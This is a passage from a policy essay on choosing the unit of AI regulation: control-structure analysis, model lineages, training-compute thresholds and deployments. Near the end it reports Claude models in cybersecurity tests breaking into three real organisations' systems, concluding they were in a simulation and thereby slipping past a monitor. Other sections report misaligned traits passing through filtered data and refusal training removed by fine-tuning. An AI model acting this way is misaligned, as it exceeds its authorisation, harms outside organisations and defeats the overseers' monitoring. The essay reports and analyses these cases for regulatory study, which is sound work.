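The last scenario is visible only when the analysis uses the widest boundary. Suppose eleven insurers use the same model, and none has to report which model it uses. The regulator sees complaints rise at all eleven and opens a separate inquiry into each claims department. The control structure also shows that the regulator has authority over the insurers but not the developer.

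Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts of a system over which its designers have some control. This is sensible advice for an engineer fixing a product, but it is circular for a legislator, who has to decide who should have control. If the insurer followed it, it would leave the developer out of the analysis because it has no authority over the developer, and the case for giving someone that authority might never come up.

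A wide boundary has a drawback too, because it can leave less room for detail about each organization. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. If an analysis has to fit two companies and a regulator into 15 boxes, it may reduce the developer's whole release process to one box. The widest analysis could then miss the gap in the developer's release tests, unless someone had also studied the developer separately.

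Two analysts can also differ within the same boundary. Holthaus found that teaching people to choose the right level of detail in a two-day workshop was a major challenge, and that most people who attended a later three-day workshop did not go on to analyze their own systems. Leveson and Thomas argue that some disagreements do little harm. An analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will miss a problem with that command in step three but should find it in step four, when looking for missing feedback. Step four does not help if the analyst left out a company or a loss. A regulator that relied on STPA could reduce the variation by specifying the losses and boundary for companies, and by asking them to submit their control structures for its staff to compare.

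### Safeguards that create new hazards

Perrow warned that safety devices are also parts of the system and can interact with the rest of it in unexpected ways. One of his examples was the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a piece of metal the builders added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The insurer could have the same kind of trouble if it installs software that pauses automatic decisions whenever the model changes. Suppose the developer issues a minor security patch, and all 1,000 weekly claims go to staff who can handle 300. If the pause lasts four weeks, the backlog grows to 2,800 claims, more than nine weeks' work, and valid claims miss the 30-day deadline. The safeguard against the first hazard has then caused the second. If all eleven insurers have installed the same safeguard, they will all need temporary staff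 at once.

An analyst can apply the same four steps to the new safeguard, and a pause that lasts too long is one of the four kinds of unsafe control action. This does not fully answer Perrow, since each round of analysis may add another control. Removing the hazard is better where possible, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters. The insurer could stop using confidence scores and send claims to staff for reasons that do not depend on the model, such as a large amount or a missing receipt. Updates would then not affect the number of referrals. The drawback is that staff would spend time on some easy claims and never see some of the doubtful ones.

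### Evidence on the method

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. But they are the method's leading advocates, and they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops for details.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a more formal evaluation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 experts from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the United Nations' civil aviation agency and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. The experts then compared their findings with the earlier assessments and with problems, previously unknown to them, that had emerged in use. They found real flaws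 that the original teams had missed.

In a survey at the end, more than two-thirds of participants agreed on every question. All participants thought STPA was better at exposing assumptions about automation and human behavior. Most believed it would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice, although they already knew what those problems were.

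This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. The survey measured opinions, and the lead author also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The experts were reviewing systems that others had already analyzed, and a second team using fault trees might also have found something new. Thomas and Van Houdt also say that success is limited without an experienced facilitator, a role that generally takes years of practice. A regulator therefore could not expect every AI company to start using STPA on short notice.

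Google first used STPA in 2020. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of the company's most complex systems took "engineer-weeks" each and found hundreds of scenarios, which engineers could address before any of them caused an outage. According to the announcement of *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026), one engineer had spent five years applying STPA, along with a companion method for investigating accidents, to dozens of internal systems.

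Klein and colleagues describe one of the flaws, which involved a program that compared each new list of road closures with the previous one and sent any differences to Google Maps. If an update failed to arrive, the closure would be on both lists at the next comparison, and the program would treat the closure as already on the map. Drivers would continue to see the closed road as open. Every component worked as designed, and the fix was to give the program feedback from the map. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaw after launch would have taken months.

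These are Google's own accounts of its successes. They do not compare the analyzed systems with similar ones that nobody analyzed, so they cannot establish how many outages STPA prevented. But they show that the method works on software with no physical machinery, at a cost a large AI company could easily afford.

There is less evidence about AI itself. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to work out how people might lose control of an AI system. They wrote prompts about how AI could cause trouble for each part of a control loop, including the controller's rules, its process model, the process under control, the sensors and the delays. They then tried the prompts on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

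Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system, such as the claims agent, can be both a controller and a process under someone else's control. But their framework covers only a simple control system in operation, and they leave systems with several AI agents or no single controller to future work. A method for studying interactions would be most useful to AI regulators in those cases. The exercise was also not designed to test whether STPA finds more problems than other methods.

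### Finished analyses and unfinished repairs

A systems-theoretic analysis can miss some of the ways a system can suffer a loss, so Klein and colleagues promise too much with their "comprehensive list". Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete, but an analyst using these categories can still overlook a context or fail to include the right companies. In *STPA for Program Management* (2025), two facilitators and a program owner spent about 50 hours analyzing a company program that selects training materials on generative AI, and they called the result accurate but "not exhaustive".

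Companies may also produce analyses for their own sake. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often carry out risk management this way, without reducing any risk. A regulator could guard against this by asking what a company changed because of its analysis and checking later whether the changes worked.

An STPA analysis may improve one system without leading to changes in similar systems elsewhere. In 2014 engineers at Rolls-Royce presented an STPA analysis of an engine control system that had already passed the usual reviews and two years of flight tests. Thomas and Van Houdt report that it found a potentially catastrophic failure and 30 other causes of unsafe behavior, which led to changes in the design. The FAA approved systems with the same purpose on other aircraft on the basis of standard analyses. One of these systems later shut down both engines in operation, in the way the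 2014 analysis had predicted, and no preventive measures followed. New procedures, requirements and software came only after a second double shutdown, and they matched the solutions from 2014. Companies are not required to tell regulators what they find with STPA, and the experts in the FAA's evaluation thought many were reluctant to do so because new concerns could delay certification.

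## The model and its descendants as the unit

The Rolls-Royce findings mattered to other manufacturers because their engine controls did the same job. AI products can be more closely related, since hundreds may run on one model or on versions of it. A regulator could therefore examine the model itself or the whole *model lineage*, meaning the model and the models derived from it.

Since a model is its parameters and architecture, fine-tuning produces a second model in the same lineage, while a new system prompt or tool does not. There are six main kinds of descent:

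| Kind of descent | What the developer does | What the new model gets from the old one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model a little further | Its parameters, slightly changed |
| Merging | Combines the parameters of several models, for instance by averaging them | Parameters from every parent |
| Compression | Stores the parameters less precisely or removes some, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | A reduced version of its parameters |
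| Distillation | Trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" | The teacher's answers, or its probabilities for each next word |
| Training on another model's output | Adds text that another model wrote to the training data | Whatever patterns the text contains |
| Succession | Uses one model to write code, design training or grade answers for the next | Perhaps only the results of its decisions |

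Fine-tuning, merging and compression pass on parameters, so a specialist can look for traces of the parent model in the new one. Distillation and training on output work through data, and the new model may have a different architecture. Succession is the loosest connection. If a developer's current model only finds a bug in the training code for the next, it is hard to say what the next model has inherited.

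### What a lineage can pass on

Suppose a model often writes login code that accepts an empty password, and 60 companies have fine-tuned it to make coding assistants. Inspectors who examined each assistant separately might have to discover the flaw 60 times. If they found it in the original model, they could warn all 60 companies at once. The developer could then repair the original, which would protect everyone who uses it through the developer's servers. The repair would not carry over to the 60 assistants, so each company would have to fine-tune the repaired model and check, as the home insurer should have done, that the change had not broken anything else.

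A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked the copy for its favorite animal, it named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Copies trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been told to prefer owls showed no such shift.

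The researchers then tested a more worrying trait by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which earlier work had found makes models behave badly in general. They had this teacher model write number lists and removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining data gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the control students. Some of these answers called for crime and violence. A student trained on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

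Cloud and colleagues explain mathematically why traits can pass between models with the same starting parameters. If the teacher takes one small step of training, a student that imitates it on any data will, except in rare special cases, move partly in the same direction. In their experiments, traits did not pass between different models, apart from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly have the same starting parameters.

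Later experiments found some transfer between unrelated models, but much less than between related ones. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), one of Alibaba's Qwen models was told to love cats and then wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a student from Meta's Llama family did so in a few percent, up from none. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting parameters, training data and architecture of small models. When teacher and student began as the same Pythia model, 97% of students came to favor the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, 14% did, and their median gain was 2.5 points.

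Skills can also spread this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen student whose accuracy at counting letters rose 16.8 percentage points after training on a better counter's answers to general instructions. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, about the same as before. Some dispute remains about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a common method of fine-tuning with adapters, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all of a model's parameters.

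The lineage is therefore a useful unit for hidden traits. If a model had a hidden flaw, its close relatives would be the most likely to pick it up from its data. This is a risk for developers, who may feel safest using data from their own earlier models.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies often use AI models to check the work of other models. Suppose three models check a set of documents, and each misses 5% of the errors. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.0125% of the errors (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the three are copies that fail identically, they will all miss the same 5%, which is 400 times as many.

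Regulators have only modest evidence for requiring checkers to come from different lineages, because models from different lineages also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to agree on their mistakes, even when their makers and architectures differed.

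Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes a panel is worth as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. Kohli counted an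 answer as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, but people disagreed with each other on many of the items, so some of the shared errors are debatable.

Studies of other tasks have found similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

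Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed the same 17. That was more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models, so testing checkers two at a time can underestimate how often they all fail together. However, errors in the answer key would also make every model look wrong, and with only 17 problems, a few such errors would affect the comparison.

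Changing one checker's family may do less good than making it more accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors. In one set of tests, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If the first checker misses 5% of errors, those correlations give the following results:

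| Second checker | Its error rate | Correlation | Errors that both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully independent | 5% | 0 | 0.25% |
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 1.96% |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 1.49% |
| Same family, twice as accurate | 2.5% | 0.36 | 1.35% |

Gorbett and colleagues' measurements of 15 models are consistent with this. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did not help.

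Shared descent explains only a small part of why models make the same mistakes. Overlapping training data and similar training methods probably explain more. A regulator that wants independent checks should ask companies to measure how often their checkers fail together, since certifying that the checkers have separate ancestry would reveal little about how often that happens.

### Why laws count training computation

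No regulator could examine every model in every lineage, so lawmakers have mostly decided which ones deserve attention by setting a *training-compute threshold*, a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Toner and Fist give several reasons for this choice in their account of workshops that two Washington think tanks held in 2023. Among models of a given type, those trained with more computation are usually more capable. Computation is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold spares small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs.

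Developers can also estimate computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that large training runs require scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments can track the companies that conduct them. Computation does not measure how dangerous a model is, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use it mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify models of concern in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats it as an initial filter.

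California nearly adopted a law that covered a model and its descendants. *SB 1047*, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep them available to the attorney general. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Copies and lightly modified versions counted as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer would have had duties concerning them too. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

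Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected in his veto message that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, keeps the 10^26 figure but uses it to identify companies.

### What to count

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a group of language models, follows European Union guidelines and calculates the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. A thousand chips that can each perform 2 × 10^15 operations a second, running for 30 days at 40% of that speed, would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the threshold in SB 1047. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to decide which chips and which days belong to the model.

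Restarted runs are one difficulty in counting a model's training compute. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations on a run that goes wrong, discards the result, and trains a new model from scratch with 9 × 10^25. The project has used 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but only 9 × 10^25 went into training the finished model. The larger number is a better guide to the developer's resources, and the smaller one is probably a better guide to the model's abilities, although the engineers may have learned something from the failed run.

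Synthetic data raises a similar question about how much of a teacher model's computation to count. A small student model may owe much of its ability to solutions that a far larger teacher wrote. Counting only the computation that produced those solutions would leave out the teacher's own training, which made them good. Counting all of the teacher's training would push some tiny models over the threshold. It would also be unclear how to treat a developer that unknowingly trained on some AI-written web pages.

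In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training encourages whatever scored well. The attempts and the scoring take computation too. Each reinforcement-learning stage in *Thomson* used 32 extra chips to run the models that judged the answers, and the report counts those chips separately. Another developer might leave them out and report a lower total for the same work. Caputo warned that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute", meaning all the computation used for training, would need quite a broad reading to cover newer reasoning models.

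With continual learning, a model's training has no fixed end. If a model has used 8 × 10^25 operations by its release and each month of updates adds 2 × 10^24, it reaches 10^26 after ten months. No single update would look important, and inspectors would have to choose which month's version to test.

Training computation could become a much worse guide to capability if models start to design their successors. Suppose a model invents a training method that needs a tenth of the computation. Its successor could then match a rival trained with 2 × 10^26 operations while using only 2 × 10^25, well under the threshold. Adding the first model's training computation to the total would not help much, since the method would be as useful if a person had invented it.

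Developers can also exploit the counting rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, and using more computation when the model runs. Toner and Fist compare the temptation to that of splitting bank transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Under SB 1047, someone might have fine-tuned a covered model ten times in a row with 2.9 × 10^25 operations each time, for a total of 2.9 × 10^26, and argued that no single step created a new covered model. Adding up computation along the lineage would close that loophole, but only if someone had recorded each step.

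### Tracing a model's parents

Such records are often missing. Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download models, hosted about 505,000 active language models at the end of 2025. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models there and 95 who use its models in their own software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

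Forty percent of producers and 45% of consumers cited undocumented base models as an obstacle, and 54% of producers cited information scattered across websites and papers. Only 22% of producers fully documented more than four-fifths of the models they released, and producers usually blamed a lack of time for the gaps. When people suspected a flaw in a parent model, they mostly tested their own model's behavior instead of tracing its ancestry. The survey was small, and only about 5–7% of those invited took part. People who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer, in which case documentation is worse than these results suggest.

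*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had supplied training data or feedback. Chae and colleagues call this "hidden heritage".

Researchers have tried to recover missing information about how models are related from the models themselves. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave 305 models the same 600 prompts and converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. They then reduced each model's answers to a short list of numbers, with similar lists for models that behave similarly. They used the distances between these lists to draw a family tree. The method needs no access to a model's parameters, and it revealed relationships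 that developers had not documented.

However, similar behavior does not prove that one model descends from another. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. This overlap is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot establish which model came from which, or whether both learned from a third.

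Parameters can provide stronger evidence. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) subtract a suspected child's parameters from the parent's and use the difference to build a third model, which represents what fine-tuning changed. If the child is genuine, its responses to test inputs, combined with the third model's, should account for the parent's. They designed the test to catch people who disguise a stolen model by deleting parameters or fine-tuning it repeatedly, and people who falsely claim to have made a model's parent. But the examiner needs both models' parameters, and getting them may require a court order. The method also covers only fine-tuning, and a distilled student can have entirely different parameters from its teacher.

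How far back to trace a model's lineage should depend on the purpose. If a lineage included every model that had influenced another, it would soon include nearly all of them, because so much AI-written text is on the web. Inspectors worried about hidden traits could start with the models that supplied parameters and any teachers that share the same base model. Someone investigating copied skills or stolen work would also want to know about teachers with different base models. A developer could easily record all of these models during training, but an outsider might never be able to identify them.

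### A model that a stranger has changed

Suppose a company publishes the weights, or trained parameters, of a model that refuses to write malware. A stranger using a pseudonym fine-tunes the refusals away, merges the result with another company's model, and compresses it to run on a laptop. The stranger uploads it under a new name without mentioning either parent model. A small firm builds a programming tutor on it, and a pupil uses the tutor to write malware that shuts down a school's network.

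Most of the causes can be found in the model's lineage. The two companies gave the model its skill at programming, and the stranger removed its refusals. But someone who examined only the models would miss the firm's decision to give schoolchildren access to an undocumented model without any filter.

Acting in time is much harder. Hugging Face could remove the stranger's file, but not the copies on other people's computers. The original developers cannot recall those copies either, and Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with them. California's legislators faced this problem with SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut their models down. An amendment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* limited this requirement to computers controlled by the developer or the operator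 of a computing cluster.

The boundary is also awkward because the merged model belongs to two lineages. If both parents had been covered models under SB 1047, the merged model would apparently have been a derivative of both. Two companies that had never heard of the stranger who merged them could then have had duties concerning the result, while the stranger would have escaped the developer's duties. Fine-tuning with 10^20 operations, for example, uses only 1/300,000 of the compute the bill required for a new covered model. Yet a small change can matter a great deal. Training Cloud and colleagues' teacher model on insecure code alone made it misbehave much more widely.

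A lineage has no legal personality, so someone else has to answer for the school's losses. Holding the original developer responsible makes some sense, because the developer is easy to find and could have kept the weights private or made the refusals harder to remove. But the developer would also have to answer for choices it did not make, and might stop publishing weights that many people use harmlessly. The stranger is more to blame but may be impossible to identify. The small firm knows nothing about the models its tutor's model descends from, but it can switch the tutor to another model within hours.

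## The deployment as the unit

The firm behind the school's tutor could also have kept its model and changed the product. If the tutor had only explained error messages in exercises set by a teacher, the same model would have been much less useful to a pupil who wanted malware. The main reason to treat the deployment as the unit of analysis is that the same weights can be fairly safe in one setting and hazardous in another.

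Suppose two pharmacy chains use the same model to read doctors' notes and print dosage labels. The model misreads one dose in 1,000, and each chain prints 2,000 labels a day, so each prints two wrong labels a day. At the first chain, a pharmacist checks every label against the note and catches 95% of the mistakes, so a patient receives a wrong label about once every ten days. The second chain dispenses from unstaffed machines, so two patients a day receive wrong labels. The risk is 20 times as high at the second chain, and testing the model alone would not reveal this difference.

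Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large developers, but they agree that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se" and that safety is often a property of the systems and processes around a model.

### Capability added outside the model

A deployment can also change what a model is able to do. Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that do not come from a better base model. They describe three kinds that already matter (inference, systems and asset gains) and three that may matter more later:

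| Kind of gain | What changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | The model gets more computation while it works on a task | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5–2.5 times more tokens (fragments of text) |
| Systems | Someone adds a scaffold, tools, elaborate prompts or narrow fine-tuning | Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw |
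| Assets | Someone adds restricted data, expertise or equipment | A government could give a model its secret list of software vulnerabilities |
| Embodiment | The model controls a machine with sensors and motors | A trick that makes a chatbot misbehave could make a robot dangerous |
| Continual learning | The model keeps learning while in use | New lessons could erase some of its safety training |
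| Diffusion | Many AI systems come into wide use and interact | One model could become so common that its subtle flaws turned up everywhere |

These categories do not quite match the boundary between a model and its surroundings. Narrow fine-tuning counts as a systems gain, but it alters the model's parameters, as continual learning usually does, so both would add a new model to the lineage.

Developers mostly test for dangerous abilities before they release a model. Gains after release make those tests less informative, partly because no developer can try every scaffold that its customers will think of. Building a scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and Goemans and colleagues point out that a technique spreads freely once people know it. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and used it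 for espionage.

Restricted assets are even harder to test for because the developer does not have them. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would have. Nobody knows whether secret data would help that much, and few organizations have any. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of trying to find the most it could ever do.

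Extra computation during use also weakens laws that count training computation. *Beyond Training* illustrates this with an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. None of the threshold rules the paper reviews attaches a duty to computation during use. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside California's SB 1047.

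A critic could reply that the base model still limits what these additions achieve. Big Sleep and many other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier, so anyone who controlled those models would still control much of the danger. Some of Goemans and colleagues' own evidence supports this. Extra computation did little for earlier models and became worthwhile only after reinforcement learning made models better at using it. Goemans and colleagues also expect complex scaffolds to achieve more with better models.

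Goemans and colleagues answer that cheap additions let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if only the best models reach the highest level. This seems right, but it supports examining some deployments rather than all of them. They acknowledge that most products built on frontier models, such as language-learning apps and legal assistants, add little to what the model can do. Tests of the model could help a regulator decide which deployments to examine more closely.

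The taxonomy leaves out hazards like the unstaffed pharmacy, where a model with no new capability does an ordinary job and nobody checks the result.

### Claude's faulty servers

In August 2025 users complained that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blames three faults in the infrastructure that ran its models. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second occasionally made out-of-place characters likely, so an English reply might contain a Thai word. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and it sometimes excluded the most likely next word. A workaround for a related problem had hidden the compiler fault since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

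The routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. On Amazon's cloud service the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000. An inspector who tested Sonnet 4 through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

By this account, the model's parameters caused none of the decline, but the company's tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

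The organization contributed to the problem by detecting it slowly. The routing fault began on August 5, and Anthropic did not release a fix until September 4. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy tests. When complaints surged on August 29, it did not immediately connect them with a routine change it had made that day to how it spread requests among servers. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and plans to run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

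### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that an update to software upstream of the bot had added outdated instructions to its prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behavior to a few lines that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging, human way. Grok tended to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

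xAI also said that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model, and that no other service using its models was affected. If so, the same weights behaved acceptably in some products and appallingly in another on the same day.

This is good evidence that the configuration was a cause, but it does not rule out the model as another cause. None of the added lines mentioned Hitler or Jews, and a different model might have taken them only as permission to be blunt. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds at least partly like a weakness in the model. Separating the two causes would require giving several models the same instructions and threads. The experiments xAI described varied the instructions instead.

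xAI as an organization had let outdated instructions reach a public product without catching them. Afterwards it deleted them, added monitoring and pre-release checks, and published the bot's new system prompt. Since the fault lasted only 16 hours, a yearly inspection of the deployment would probably have missed it. A regulator that examines deployments has to find out how a company controls changes between inspections.

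### Tests connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The models were being tested on breaking into fictional targets. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a partner company's test environment connected. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two affected organizations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

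Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the models themselves are inclined to act in ways their developer did not intend. It revised that view six weeks later, in its September assessment. Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause, but concludes that the models had two faults of their own. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm.

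Researchers reran the models from points in the original records and changed the information the models received. Claude Mythos 5, the model that worried the company most, was more likely to mention possible harm when given stronger signs that the systems were real, but it generally continued the attack unless the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the altered record suggested that nobody had authorized the attack.

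The researchers also tested several models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Since the set-up was the same, the gap reflects differences between the models. The 30% is harder to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

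Whether these faults could hurt anyone depended on the configuration. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later ran its filters for hacking requests on three of the incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three.

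A flaw in the model weakened a safeguard in the deployment. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the organization's part. The company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. In a company-wide security drive that spring, it had overlooked tests, especially those run by partners. Partners must now commit to verifying that an environment is isolated before each test and to monitoring the models in real time. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which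 still apply if someone leaves a connection open. The statement "you do not have internet access" would then be false.

Management had also influenced the model itself. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught it to respect limits. It released the version without them, mainly because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior. It has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, for an independent investigation.

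In all three cases, someone could have prevented the harm by changing the deployment, whether or not the model was also at fault, so the deployment is a good point of control. It is less satisfactory as the thing to inspect, because an inspector who studied only the test environment would not have learned why Anthropic chose one version of Mythos 5 over the other.

### Regulating a use

Legislators can regulate a use of AI without examining any particular deployment. A *use-based rule* attaches duties to a purpose, such as hiring or lending, regardless of who pursues it or what software they use. The two pharmacy chains use AI for the same purpose, but their deployments are very different. A single deployment can also serve several purposes, as when an office assistant drafts a menu and ranks job applicants. A law can combine the two approaches by applying only to certain purposes and then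 examining each deployment that serves them.

Supporters argue that use-based rules let developers experiment without obtaining licenses or meeting detailed technical standards. Such rules can also address risks that depend on what people do with a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses its own model to trade on financial markets. A use-based rule could cover that developer and every other firm that trades in the same way.

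Their main example of the approach is a Texas bill that legislators considered seriously until mid-March 2025. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* defined an AI system as "high-risk" if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, with some exceptions. A consequential decision was one that affected people's access to services and opportunities such as loans, insurance, healthcare and jobs, or the terms they were offered. Developers, distributors and deployers would all have had duties to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess the effects of their systems, assign people to oversee the decisions and, according to the National Law Review, report a discriminatory decision within ten days of learning of it. Texas instead adopted a law in June 2025 that prohibits certain uses of AI and requires disclosures about government AI, according to *TRAIGA*, a summary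 by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Ball and Ramakrishnan first object that users cannot detect or correct flaws that training has built into a model. Someone who buys access to a deceptive model usually cannot discover the deception and may be its victim. They argue that it makes little sense to rely on users to deal with a model that might blackmail them.

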